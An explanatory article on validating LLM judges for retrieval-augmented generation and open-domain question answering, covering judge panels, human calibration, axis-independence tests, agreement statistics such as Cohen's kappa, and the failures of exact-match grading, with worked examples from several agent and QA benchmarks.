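# Validating LLM judges for retrieval-augmented generation and open-domain question answering with methods from agent benchmarks

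## LLM judges and the three checks used to validate them

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade the output of another AI system. Developers use one when a simple program cannot do the grading and human graders would cost too much. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which the judge receives an item, a criterion such as accuracy or fluency, and sometimes a reference text to compare the item with. It may assess one item at a time, two side by side, or a whole list. It returns a score, a label or a ranking, sometimes with an explanation. One model can do this alone, or several can grade the same item as a panel.

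The judge is a language model and makes mistakes, so anyone who publishes its scores has to show that they are reliable. The set of checks used to show this is called a validation protocol. Makers of agent benchmarks, which test AI systems on multi-step computer tasks, rely on three checks in particular. It is less clear how much of this protocol works for grading answers to factual questions.

### One question, three kinds of evaluation

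An example question is "Who was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes?" The answer is Marie Curie, who won for physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911.

In open-domain question answering (QA), a system answers a question without an accompanying passage. The benchmark includes a reference answer, here "Marie Curie". The grader that takes the least compute is exact match (EM), which accepts an answer only if its text equals the reference, ignoring differences such as capitals and punctuation. EM accepts "marie curie." but rejects "Maria Skłodowska-Curie", although it names the same woman. Such failures are a large part of the case for a judge. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a benchmark for the answer-writing stage of search-based systems, defines its judge as a function of the question, the reference answer and the generated answer. The function returns 1 if the generated answer is consistent in meaning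 with the reference, and 0 otherwise.

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system first searches for passages that seem relevant to the question, then passes them to a language model, which writes an answer and often cites the passages it used. Evaluation can therefore cover the passages as well as the answer. *The RAT* (2026), which proposes a statistical model for evaluating RAG systems, includes the prompts for two yes/no judges. One judge receives the question and the documents and decides whether the documents are sufficient to answer the question. The other also receives the answer and decides whether it is relevant, considering whether it covers every aspect of the question and gives only correct information from the documents.

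Suppose the search returns a single passage about the 1903 physics prize, and the model writes "Marie Curie" from what it learned in training. The first judge should reply "No". The answer is correct because it agrees with the reference, but it is not faithful because the passage does not support it. Faithfulness is sometimes called "groundedness" or "support". Conversely, if the only passage is a web page that wrongly credits Linus Pauling, the answer "Linus Pauling" is faithful but incorrect. The *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025), on a competition between RAG systems, scores correctness against a reference answer and faithfulness against the retrieved passages. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) makes the same distinction for citations, since an answer can be correct even when the sources it cites do not support its claims. Each quality that a judge scores, such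 as correctness or faithfulness, is called an axis.

An agent is a language model that acts through software. *Claw-Eval* (2026), an agent benchmark, lists typical abilities such as calling tools, navigating file systems, querying databases and coordinating several applications. For an agent, the Nobel question might become a task to find the first double laureate, save the name and the two years to a file, and email the file to a colleague. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) records such a run turn by turn as thoughts, actions and observations, and keeps the logs of the services the agent used and a snapshot of the final workspace. A program can check the file for the name and the mail log for messages that nobody requested. The judge assesses the rest, such as whether the agent searched efficiently and whether it verified the years before writing them down.

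### The three checks

The first check is a judge panel, in which several LLM judges grade the same items and developers compare or combine the scores. This guards against the quirks of a single model. If a system's score changes a good deal when a different judge grades the same answers, the score partly reflects the judge. The protection depends on the judges making different mistakes, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of LLM judges, measures the correlation between judges' errors as well as their accuracy and agreement.

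Human calibration compares the judge's scores with human labels on a sample of the same items and, where needed, corrects the judge's scores. It is meant to catch consistent bias, such as a tendency to accept wrong answers when they are fluent. "Calibration" also has a separate common meaning, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

The axis-independence test applies when one judge scores several axes. Developers check whether the scores carry separate information, usually by computing how strongly they correlate. The test looks for the halo effect, in which the judge's overall impression of an answer influences all its scores. For example, a well-written answer may score high on correctness, faithfulness and relevance because of its prose, in which case the three scores provide about as much information as one.

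Wu and colleagues run all three checks on the judge in ClawTrack. The second and third have older names in measurement theory, which Chehbouni and colleagues apply to LLM judges. Comparison with human labels tests for convergent validity, which means that a measure correlates with other measures of the same thing. The axis test addresses discriminant validity, which concerns whether a measure has picked up something other than its target.

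### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same label. In their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio give two reasons why it cannot be compared across studies. First, graders agree by chance more often when there are fewer labels. Two people who guess at random agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Second, graders agree by chance more often when one label is much more common than the others.

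The second problem is serious for question answering because a good system gets most questions right. For example, a human grader might find 95 of 100 answers right and 5 wrong. Judge A accepts all 100, while Judge B accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones.

| | Judge A accepts | Judge A rejects | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 right answers | 95 | 0 | 91 | 4 |
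| 5 wrong answers | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Both judges agree with the human on 95 answers out of 100. Judge A, however, need not have read any of them.

Cohen's kappa separates the two. It subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, and divides by the most that could be achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each grader uses each label. The human calls 95% of the answers right and Judge A calls 100% right, so by chance both would say "right" on 0.95 × 1.00 = 0.95 of the items and both would say "wrong" on 0.05 × 0 = 0. Chance agreement is therefore 0.95, the same as observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Judge B accepts 92 answers and rejects 8. Its chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.878, which gives a kappa of (0.95 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878), or about 0.59.

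Two further measures are the true positive rate, which is the share of good answers that a judge accepts, and the true negative rate, which is the share of bad answers that it rejects. Judge A's rates are 100% and 0%, and Judge B's are about 96% and 80%. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Zhu recommends reporting the complements of these rates, the false-reject and false-accept rates, when the direction of a judge's errors matters. Kappa doesn't reveal that direction, because a lenient judge and a strict one can have the same kappa. In small samples, however, a few verdicts can change the rates substantially. Judge B's 80% is based on five bad answers, so changing one verdict would move it by 20 percentage points.

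Kappa can also be low despite high raw agreement when one label dominates. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) discuss a table of 100 items in which two raters both say "yes" to 90 and disagree on the other ten. Raw agreement is 90%, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa falls slightly below zero. They consider this a paradox and prefer a different index. For validating a judge, the low value seems reasonable, since the table gives no evidence that the raters can agree on a "no". Reporting the true positive and true negative rates alongside kappa makes it easier to interpret.

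Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement corrected for chance, but it works with any number of raters and with missing labels. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also weight disagreements by severity, so that on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 counts less than a 1 against a 5. Alpha estimates chance agreement from all raters' labels pooled together, whereas kappa uses each rater's own label frequencies, so the two can differ slightly. For example, Judge A has an alpha of about −0.02 and a kappa of 0.

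For numerical scores, researchers mostly report correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how closely their rank orders match. Neither measures agreement, so both equal 1 if a judge gives every answer exactly one point more than the human does. That difference hardly matters for ranking systems, but it matters a great deal when a pass mark decides what counts as correct. Correlations over single answers can also differ from correlations over the average scores of whole systems, because a judge can order the systems well while misgrading many individual answers. Although a high correlation between a judge and a human is desirable, one between two axes scored by the same judge may be a sign of halo.

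### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if its verdicts are repeatable and valid if they are correct. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes test-retest reliability as a judge's agreement with itself when it grades the same items repeatedly. The paper also shows that a judge can be perfectly repeatable without being valid, for example if it always picks whichever of two answers comes first, regardless of their content.

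Chehbouni and colleagues link reliability to random error, which makes results vary from one run to the next, and validity to systematic error. Asking a judge five times and averaging the results reduces random error but leaves systematic error unchanged. The same limit applies to a panel of judges that share a bias. Artstein and Poesio warn that human observers can also agree because they share a prejudice and still be objectively wrong.

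Shankar and Bangdiwala report a usage in which agreement with a gold standard is called validity and agreement with another rater is called reliability. By that usage, comparing judges with one another tests reliability, and human calibration tests validity, provided the human labels are good enough to serve as the standard. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that they often are, because studies define the same criterion differently and give annotators vague instructions. Factual questions are less open to this problem than a criterion like fluency, but annotators must still decide whether "Curie" alone is an acceptable answer, since Pierre Curie also won a Nobel Prize.

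*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests of validity. The verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the answer's quality, and it should change when even a small edit does. For the Nobel question, replacing "Marie Curie" with "Maria Skłodowska-Curie" should not affect the verdict, but replacing it with "Irène Joliot-Curie", her daughter, should reverse it. Judge A always passes the first test and fails the second because its verdict doesn't change in either case. People still have to decide which edits change the correct verdict, since using a language model for that would make the test circular.

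### Transferring a procedure and transferring a result

Someone building a RAG benchmark can reuse both procedures and results from an agent benchmark. One such procedure is to draw a random sample of outputs, have two people label it, and compute the judge's true positive and true negative rates. Results include a published kappa, a correction factor, or the conclusion that a certain model makes the best judge. A procedure transfers if its steps can be repeated in the new setting and still catch the failure they were designed for, but a result transfers only if it still holds there.

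A judge's kappa on one benchmark may not transfer to another, even if its error rates stay the same, because kappa also depends on the share of answers that are right. Take a judge that accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. Its kappa against perfect human labels is 0.75 on a benchmark where half the answers are right, but about 0.55 on one where 95% are right. Similarly, Zhu notes that reliability coefficients from classical test theory, the statistics of educational and psychological testing, depend on how varied the graded responses are as well as on the judge. According to Zhu, a claim about the judge itself needs either gold labels or a deliberate change to the judge, such as new wording in its prompt.

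The true positive and true negative rates seem more likely to transfer because they do not depend on the share of right answers in this way, but they do depend on the kinds of answers being judged. A judge that easily rejects "Albert Einstein" may accept "Marie Curie, in 1903 and 1912", and its true negative rate will be lower on a benchmark full of such near misses. Checking whether the old rate still holds requires fresh labels, which means repeating the procedure.

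### What differs between the two settings

Agents often leave evidence besides the text they write. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contrasts judges that rate a text by how plausible it looks with systems that query the state of a computer, run code or inspect an execution trace. When a task ends with a file in a folder, a program can determine part of the grade, which leaves less for the judge to decide. The division is not absolute, since ClawTrack also gives its graders reference solutions. A question-answering system, though, usually produces only text.

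Question answering provides reference answers and, in RAG, the retrieved passages. These help a judge but can also mislead it. If a reference answer is out of date or omits an acceptable alternative, a judge that follows it will reject correct answers. Every other judge that reads the same reference will do the same, so a faulty reference can make a whole panel agree on the wrong verdict, whichever models are in it.

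Answers also come in many forms. One system replies with a name, another with a paragraph that has the right name but a wrong date, and a third with "probably Marie Curie, but I am not certain". Human annotators need a rule for each kind of answer to label consistently, and a judge whose prompt contains a different rule will disagree with them even if it interprets every answer correctly.

The axes are also more closely related in RAG than in agent benchmarks. An agent can reach its goal inefficiently, or work efficiently without verifying anything, so efficiency and verification can vary fairly independently. In RAG, an answer that the passages fully support must be correct if the passages are accurate and address the question. On a benchmark with good retrieval, correctness and faithfulness scores would therefore correlate even if the judge made no mistakes, so a high correlation alone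 could not establish halo.

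## How the agent benchmark ClawTrack validates its judge

ClawTrack has 320 tasks, 40 in each of eight fields such as finance, law and travel. Agents carry them out in a simulated workspace with more than 25 mock services, including email and a calendar. Wu and colleagues tested 21 language models as agents, gave each three attempts per task, and collected more than 16,000 trials. Every trial receives a task score for the result, which comes partly from programs, and a process score for how the agent worked, which comes entirely from an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The three checks concern the process score.

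### How the judge scores a turn

The judge rates each turn from 0 to 1 on four axes. Goal alignment is whether the agent pursues the right sub-goal, and efficiency is whether it avoids redundant steps. Information utilization is whether it uses the evidence it already has, and result verification is whether it checks intermediate results before relying on them. Wu and colleagues combine the four as follows:

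turn score = goal alignment × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × information utilization + 0.2 × result verification)

Goal alignment multiplies the rest of a turn's score because efficient work on the wrong sub-goal has no value. The process score is the average of all turn scores. A trial passes only if its task score is at least 0.75 and its process score is at least 0.60.

In one published example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a university experiment paper, extract the dimensions of a fish bag and compute its volume.

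| Turn | Goal alignment | Efficiency | Information utilization | Result verification | Turn score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches the web | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.860 |
| 2. Opens a relevant page | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.630 |
| 3. Opens an irrelevant page | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.066 |
| 4. Opens the correct source | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.738 |
| 5. Consults more sources | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.738 |
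| 6. Answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.940 |

The answer was right, so the task score is 1.0. The process score is 0.662, and without the third turn it would be about 0.78.

Under this formula, some judging errors change the turn score much more than others. If the other three axes are all 0.9, an error of 0.2 in goal alignment changes the turn score by 0.18. The same error in result verification can never change it by more than 0.04.

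Each task has its own rubric, which describes five levels on each axis with about two example behaviours per level. The rubrics contain 12,541 items in total, or about 39 per task. For a task that reconciles a month's sales across three files, the top efficiency level includes reading all three in a single call, and the top verification level includes checking that the matched records and the exceptions add up to the total. Human experts wrote the rubrics for 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 derived a general method from these and wrote the rest, which people then reviewed.

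Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of the rubrics, applies them as the judge, and also competes as an agent. On the 229 tasks without images or video, it has the highest average process score, 0.670, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 0.660. These scores may be deserved, and GPT-5.5 scores higher than Opus 4.8 on the 91 multimodal tasks, 0.617 to 0.602. Still, a validation protocol for this judge should be able to detect a preference for Claude models.

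### Other judges on the same runs

Wu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 grade the same recorded runs. The correlation between every pair of judges exceeded 0.77, and the mean was 0.81. Only one of these four judges contributes to the published scores, so the comparison is a robustness check. It is good evidence that a different judge would have ordered the runs similarly.

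Wu and colleagues go further and conclude that the rubrics, not the judges' prior inclinations, determine the assessment. That seems too strong. All four judges had the rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have agreed without them. The two Gemini models agreed most closely, at 0.871, which suggests that a judge's origin still matters somewhat. A mistake in a rubric would also mislead all four judges.

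These correlations also don't reveal differences in strictness, which matter here because ClawTrack uses a pass mark. Of the 20 models tested on the non-multimodal tasks, 15 have an average process score within 0.05 of the 0.60 pass mark, so a judge that scored every run 0.05 lower could fail many runs that now pass.

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores of a panel of three LLM judges. Its agents investigate ten hacked machines and write reports on the intrusion that include a repair plan. Security experts divided the cases into 280 checkpoints, each worth up to three points for detecting a problem and up to two for planning the fix. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro grade every report independently. Any two judges gave the same score on 72% to 75% of checkpoints, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.87.

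Wang and colleagues also compared each judge with the panel average, separately for each family of agents. The GPT judge was the strictest, and no judge noticeably favoured agents from its own family. This comparison tests directly for self-preference, unlike a table of correlations between judges. ClawTrack's four sets of grades would allow the same comparison.

Wang and colleagues add that averaging removes the influence of strictness, but it only replaces one judge's strictness with the panel's average. Strictness that is the same for every agent doesn't change the ranking, so averaging isn't needed to correct for it. Averaging helps more with mistakes on individual checkpoints, though less when the three judges tend to make the same mistakes than when they err independently.

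### How pooling systems inflates agreement

Agreement between judges also depends on how much the graded systems differ. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a benchmark that tests whether chatbots encourage users to become emotionally attached to them. A language model plays the user in conversations of up to 12 turns with one of eight chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 then rate each chatbot reply from 0 to 3 on seven signals.

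Across all 800 conversations, the rank correlation between the two judges' overall scores was 0.80. Singh and colleagues also calculated it separately for the 100 conversations with each chatbot. These correlations averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.17 for GPT-5 nano to 0.82 for Gemini 3 Flash.

A simple model shows how the same judges can produce both figures. In the model, each judge's score is the true quality of a conversation plus an independent error with a variance of 1. If true quality also has a variance of 1 within a single chatbot, the correlation between the judges is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Pooling several chatbots whose average quality differs increases the variance of true quality. If it adds 3, the correlation rises to 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, although neither judge has become more accurate.

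Range restriction would explain the lower figure, and the data from Singh and colleagues fit this explanation well. Judges agreed more on chatbots whose scores varied more, with a correlation of 0.95 across the eight chatbots. For the two Claude chatbots, the judges' scores were closer together in absolute terms than for any other system, yet the rank correlations were below 0.3. Nearly all of these conversations scored low, so there was little difference between them for the judges to rank.

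Both figures are correct, but they have different uses. The pooled figure is relevant to a leaderboard of very different systems. Someone who changes the search component of a RAG system and wants to know whether its answers improved needs the within-system figure, or something close to it.

ClawTrack's agents also differ widely in strength. The share of non-multimodal tasks they pass in at least one of three attempts ranges from 18.9% to 76.4%. Wu and colleagues describe their correlations between judges as task-level and don't break them down by agent. If the calculation pools agents, part of the 0.81 correlation reflects how easy it is to tell a strong agent from a weak one, and the judges' agreement on a single agent's runs could be much lower.

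The two CoMPASS judges also used the scale differently. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 52.4% of turns a score of 0, while GPT-5.2 gave only 8.9% that score. Their rankings of the eight chatbots were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98, but the rank correlation does not show how often they disagreed in the 24 tests Singh and colleagues had planned. Each test examined whether a particular kind of pressure from the user raised a chatbot's score above its score in ordinary conversations. The judges disagreed about statistical significance in ten of these tests and about the direction of the effect in seven.

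### Fifty turns scored by experts

For human calibration, Wu and colleagues recruited three experts with backgrounds in software engineering, data analysis and compliance auditing. After practicing on five other turns, the experts independently scored 50 turns, two from each of 25 tasks, using the judge's rubrics. Each turn was scored on four axes, giving 200 pairs of the judge's score and the average of the three human scores. The Pearson correlation was 0.912 and Cohen's kappa was 0.851. The correlation was highest for goal alignment, at 0.924, and lowest for result verification, at 0.886.

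The 200 pairs are not independent, since four come from each turn and eight from each task. Treating the 50 turns as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.85 to 0.95 for the overall correlation. Treating only the 25 tasks as independent widens it to about 0.81 to 0.96. Even 0.81 is high, so the sample is large enough to show that the judge and the experts broadly agree.

The validation sample is too small to show where the judge is unreliable. Each of the eight fields contributes only about six turns, so the study could easily miss a weakness in legal tasks, for example. It could also easily miss a bias towards Claude agents. The study doesn't report an equivalent of the true negative rate either, which here would be the share of bad turns that the judge marks as bad.

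The kappa calls for more caution than the correlation. Kappa compares categories, but the experts scored in steps of 0.2, while the judge's published scores include 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Wu and colleagues must have rounded the judge's scores and the human averages to a common scale, but they don't give the rule. They also report a kappa of 0.874 among the three experts and conclude that the judge performs about as well as an individual annotator. They report the same figure for the experts who wrote the first 40 rubrics, a different group with a different task, so one of the two figures may be an error.

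Comparing 0.851 with 0.874 also favours the judge, because an average of three people contains less individual error than any one of them and so is easier to agree with. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such an effect can be. The benchmark uses labels on 23 axes to describe how agents handle everyday tasks, and three people labelled 17 runs on every axis. Its chosen judge, Qwen3.8-27B, agreed with the human majority on 83.5% of labels, but with the three individuals on only 70%, 82% and 65%. Part of the gap arises because the majority comparison leaves out the 27 of 391 labels on which all three people disagreed, which are presumably among the hardest.

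Song and colleagues handle the dependence between labels better than ClawTrack does. They calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole runs, so 23 labels from one run are not treated as independent. The same method would be easy to use in a RAG benchmark whose judge scores each answer on several axes.

SecRespond has more graded items but only one human grader. Wang and colleagues asked a security expert to grade ten runs on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The correlation with the judges was 0.96, and a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, was 0.94. The scores were within one point of each other on 98% of checkpoints. This last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on the planning scale of 0 to 2, only scores of 0 and 2 differ by more than one point. With a single expert, it is also impossible to compare the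 judges' agreement with agreement between humans, and any peculiarity in that expert's grading becomes part of the standard.

Wu and colleagues offer further evidence that their process scores are meaningful. They trained three models on 5,000 successful runs each, chosen either at random or for their high process scores. For the largest model, the average task score was 0.637 with the selected runs and 0.551 with the random ones. The task score does not include the process score, so the gain does not just reflect how the process judge scores runs. However, the selected runs may have differed in other ways, such as which agent produced them.

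### Correlations between the axes

Over 13,641 trials, the correlations between ClawTrack's four axes ranged from 0.49 to 0.67. Squared, these mean that any two axes share 24% to 45% of their variance. Wu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the axes capture complementary aspects of an agent's work. The axes are certainly not duplicates, but it is harder to tell whether their overlap comes from the agents' work or from the judge.

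In the third turn of the fish-bag task, the agent opens an irrelevant page. This is off-goal, wasteful and uninformative, so three scores should fall together, and they do. A bad overall impression of the turn would produce the same pattern, so the drop doesn't show that the judge assessed the three qualities separately.

The correlations between the axes also depend partly on the prompt. The judge gives all four scores in a single response, and the prompt tells it that all the axes rarely deserve the same score and that it should ask itself whether similar scores reflect one overall impression. This instruction may well reduce halo, but it may also push apart scores that should be equal. Measuring its effect on the correlations would require a run without it.

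Result verification has the weakest correlations with the other axes, at most 0.55, and Wu and colleagues call it the most independent. But in the fish-bag task, its score for five of the six turns is 0.50, which they describe as the default for turns before the last. Some of the apparent independence may come from this default, since a constant score can't vary with the other axes.

The experts scored the same four axes under the same instruction to treat each one separately, so the correlations between their scores would help explain the judge's. If the experts' scores also correlated at about 0.6 across axes, the judge's correlations would probably reflect the agents' work, whereas a correlation of only 0.3 would make halo in the judge the likelier explanation. Wu and colleagues report how well the judge agreed with the experts on each axis, but not how the experts' scores correlated across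 axes. Fifty turns might be too few to distinguish these explanations anyway, since a correlation of 0.6 in a sample of that size has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.39 to 0.75.

The high agreement on each axis is some indirect evidence that the judge scores the axes separately. A judge working from a single impression could match the experts this closely on all four axes only if the experts' scores also moved together. That remains possible, because the experts and the judge may share a halo effect, where an overall impression influences every score. Stricter tests also compare the judge's score on one axis with human scores on another.

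AgentHabit needs a different method because its labels have no natural order. When information is missing, for example, an agent may ask and wait, state an assumption, or make one silently. The AgentHabit judge labels one axis at a time without seeing its other labels, although it could still form the same impression each time it reads a run. Song and colleagues tested all 253 pairs of axes on 3,612 runs with two measures.

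Cramér's V compares how often two labels occur together with how often they would if the axes were unrelated. It runs from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible. The uncertainty coefficient, U, is the share of uncertainty about one axis's label that knowing the other axis's label removes. Unlike V, it can change depending on which of the two labels is known. Knowing how well an agent kept to the requested scope removed 32.6% of the uncertainty about how far it personalised its answer, but knowing how far it personalised its answer removed only 4.5% of the uncertainty about how well it kept to the scope.

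By the usual conventions for V, 53 of the 253 pairs had a medium or large association, 15 of them large. But the average U was only 3.4%, and Song and colleagues conclude that most axes capture different aspects of behaviour. The two results are compatible, partly because U is much smaller than V for the same data. If two yes/no axes each split evenly and match in 65 of 100 runs, V is 0.30, a medium association, while U is under 7%. If they match in 80, V is 0.60 and U is 28%.

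For yes/no axes, V equals the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, and by convention an association of 0.5 or more is large. Nearly all of ClawTrack's correlations between axes would count as large by this standard. The axes can still be useful, but they overlap more than the word "complementary" suggests.

An average over 253 pairs of axes can also hide a few redundant pairs. Knowing how often an agent searched the web removed 66.7% of the uncertainty about when it searched, partly because an agent that never searches gets the corresponding label on both axes. A RAG benchmark with three axes has only three pairs, so it would have to examine each one.

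Song and colleagues also guard against the pooling problem in their significance tests. They shuffle the labels on one axis, but only among runs of the same model on the same task, and count how often the shuffled labels produce an association as strong as the observed one. A pair of habits doesn't pass this test if the two go together only because certain models have both. After correction for multiple testing, 88 pairs passed. ClawTrack's correlations have no such control, so they may partly reflect that strong agents are better at everything.

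### What the protocol assumes

ClawTrack measures agreement between graders who read the same detailed, task-specific rubric. Benchmarks for open-domain QA more often supply a short reference answer and one general instruction for every question. A developer could generate a rubric for each question, as Wu and colleagues do for each task, and then repeat their checks. The figures of 0.81 and 0.912 would not apply to the new rubrics, which would need their own checks.

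The process score also requires a visible trace. The fish-bag task ends in a single number, so it could serve as an ordinary factual question. But a QA benchmark would check only the final answer and mark it correct, without capturing the detour in the third turn or most of what the four axes measure. A RAG system does provide its retrieved passages, but they don't show how the model used them.

Finally, averaging scores or applying a pass mark assumes that every grader means the same thing by a given score. ClawTrack encourages this consistency by tying each score level to concrete behaviour in the task. The judges in CoMPASS shared a four-point scale and its definitions but still disagreed about when a reply deserved a 0. In question answering, where the verdict is often "correct" or "incorrect", a similar difference in strictness would change the verdict on borderline answers and therefore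 each system's reported accuracy.

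## Where exact match fails in open-domain QA and what replaces it

Open-domain QA benchmarks graded answers by comparing strings long before language models could act as judges. String comparison takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, but only its acceptances, not its rejections, are reliable enough to validate a judge against.

### One question, six answers

Exact match converts the system's answer and the reference answer to lowercase, removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and then checks whether the two strings are identical. If the benchmark lists several reference answers, matching any one of them is enough. The method comes from reading comprehension, where systems copied their answers from a passage, so it was reasonable to expect identical wording.

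Token F1 gives partial credit by comparing words without regard to their order. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

With several references, the highest F1 counts. A containment test accepts an answer if the normalised reference appears anywhere inside it.

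Suppose the question is "In what month and year did Marie Curie die?" and the reference answer is "July 1934". The table below scores six possible answers. Its last two columns apply the written rules of two judge prompts. The first prompt is for SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). The second is from *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) and allows only "correct" and "incorrect".

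| Form | Answer | EM | F1 | Containment | SimpleQA rules | Ross and colleagues' rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | July 1934 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | Correct | Correct |
| Full sentence | Marie Curie died in July 1934. | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | Correct | Correct |
| More specific | 4 July 1934 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | Correct | Correct |
| Less specific | 1934 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | Incorrect or not attempted | Incorrect |
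| List | July 1934 or April 1906 | 0 | 0.57 | 1 | Incorrect | Correct |
| Refusal | I could not find the date. | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | Not attempted | Incorrect |

The full sentence has a lower F1 than the bare year or the pair of dates, so any pass mark low enough to accept the sentence also accepts the other two. If the sentence continues "at a sanatorium in France", its F1 falls to 0.33, although the answer is just as good. In *CFMatch*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) measured how much the pass mark matters by hand-labelling 1,688 answers on ROPES, a reading-comprehension test about cause and effect. F1 disagreed with their labels on 303 answers at a pass mark of 0.3, 51 at 0.5 and 100 at 0.7.

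Containment handles the sentence and the full date correctly, but it also accepts the pair of dates, even though one of them must be wrong. The two judge prompts also produce different verdicts on that answer.

### What EM missed on NQ-Open

In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) showed how badly EM could distort a comparison of systems. They drew 301 questions from NQ-Open, a popular benchmark, and collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems. Two of the researchers, who could use a search engine, judged every answer without knowing which system had produced it or whether it was a reference answer. A third person settled the 202 answers on which they disagreed.

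One of the systems was InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Given only the question, it scored 12.6% by EM and 71.4% by human judgment. When the prompt also contained 64 example questions with answers, it scored 33.9% by EM and 75.8% by human judgment, the best human score of any system. The system with the highest EM score gained less from human judgment, going from 53.2% to 73.1%.

The human judges accepted 493 answers that EM had rejected. About half (50.3%) gave the reference answer in different words, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Another 20.6% answered list-style questions whose references left out some valid answers, and 15.0% were more or less specific than the reference. EM rejected most of the rest because of faulty data, including ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers.

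Kamalloo and colleagues then tried three automatic replacements for EM on the same answers. BEM, a small classifier that decides whether two answers to a question are equivalent, still rejected 217 of the 493. Used as judges, InstructGPT rejected 149 and GPT-4 rejected 137. All three methods accepted most of the answers that differed from the reference in wording or specificity, but they did little better than EM where the data were faulty.

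The replacements also accepted wrong answers, an error that EM rarely makes. Given only the question, InstructGPT gave 86 wrong answers, 47 of which contained claims that no source supported. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of those 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. Their true negative rates on this system's answers were therefore at most 65%, 79% and 90%.

The InstructGPT judge was too lenient with the InstructGPT set-up that had no examples and too strict with the one that had them, so it ranked the two in the wrong order, giving them 77.1% and 67.8% respectively. A preference for its own answers can't easily explain this, because the same model wrote both sets, and BEM made the same reversal. The form of the answers is a likelier cause, since the set-up without examples tended to produce long statements with extra detail. These error rates are mainly of historical interest because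 current judges are much stronger, but a developer whose prompt change makes answers longer still has reason to recheck the judge.

### BEM, CFMatch and the rules of quiz contests

BEM was trained only on data from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and its advantage over EM did not transfer to ROPES. It had removed over half of EM's failures on NQ-Open, but on ROPES, Li and colleagues found that BEM's judgments differed from human labels on 702 of the 1,688 answers, whereas EM wrongly rejected only 102. BEM treated "Wednesday" and "Thursday" as equivalent, and also "more" and "less".

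Li and colleagues propose replacing exact match with CFMatch, which combines F1 with a classifier of under one megabyte. The written rules behind CFMatch are probably more reusable than the metric itself. They adapted these rules largely from human quiz contests, including the American game show *Jeopardy!*. The seven rules cover aliases, numbers, missing detail, extra detail, similar wording with a different meaning, inaccurate content, and correct answers not in the reference list.

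The rules settle cases on which reasonable annotators might differ. "August 3, 2009" is acceptable when the reference is "2009", but "beetle and formicidae" is not acceptable for "beetle". If the reference gives a giraffe's height as "16-20 feet", then "18 feet" is wrong because the answer must be a range. GPT-4, which generated most of the training examples from these rules, had the most trouble with numbers. For example, it often treated "2008-2010" and "2010" as equivalent. A benchmark can avoid some of these errors by choosing a scoring rule to suit the type of answer, as the RAG benchmark RetailBridge does.

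### An acceptance is worth more than a rejection

Ross and colleagues gave four small language models questions about fictional events and up to five documents per question. They scored 171,228 answers by exact match and with an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B. The two methods disagreed on 32.0% of the answers, and in every disagreement the judge accepted an answer that exact match rejected.

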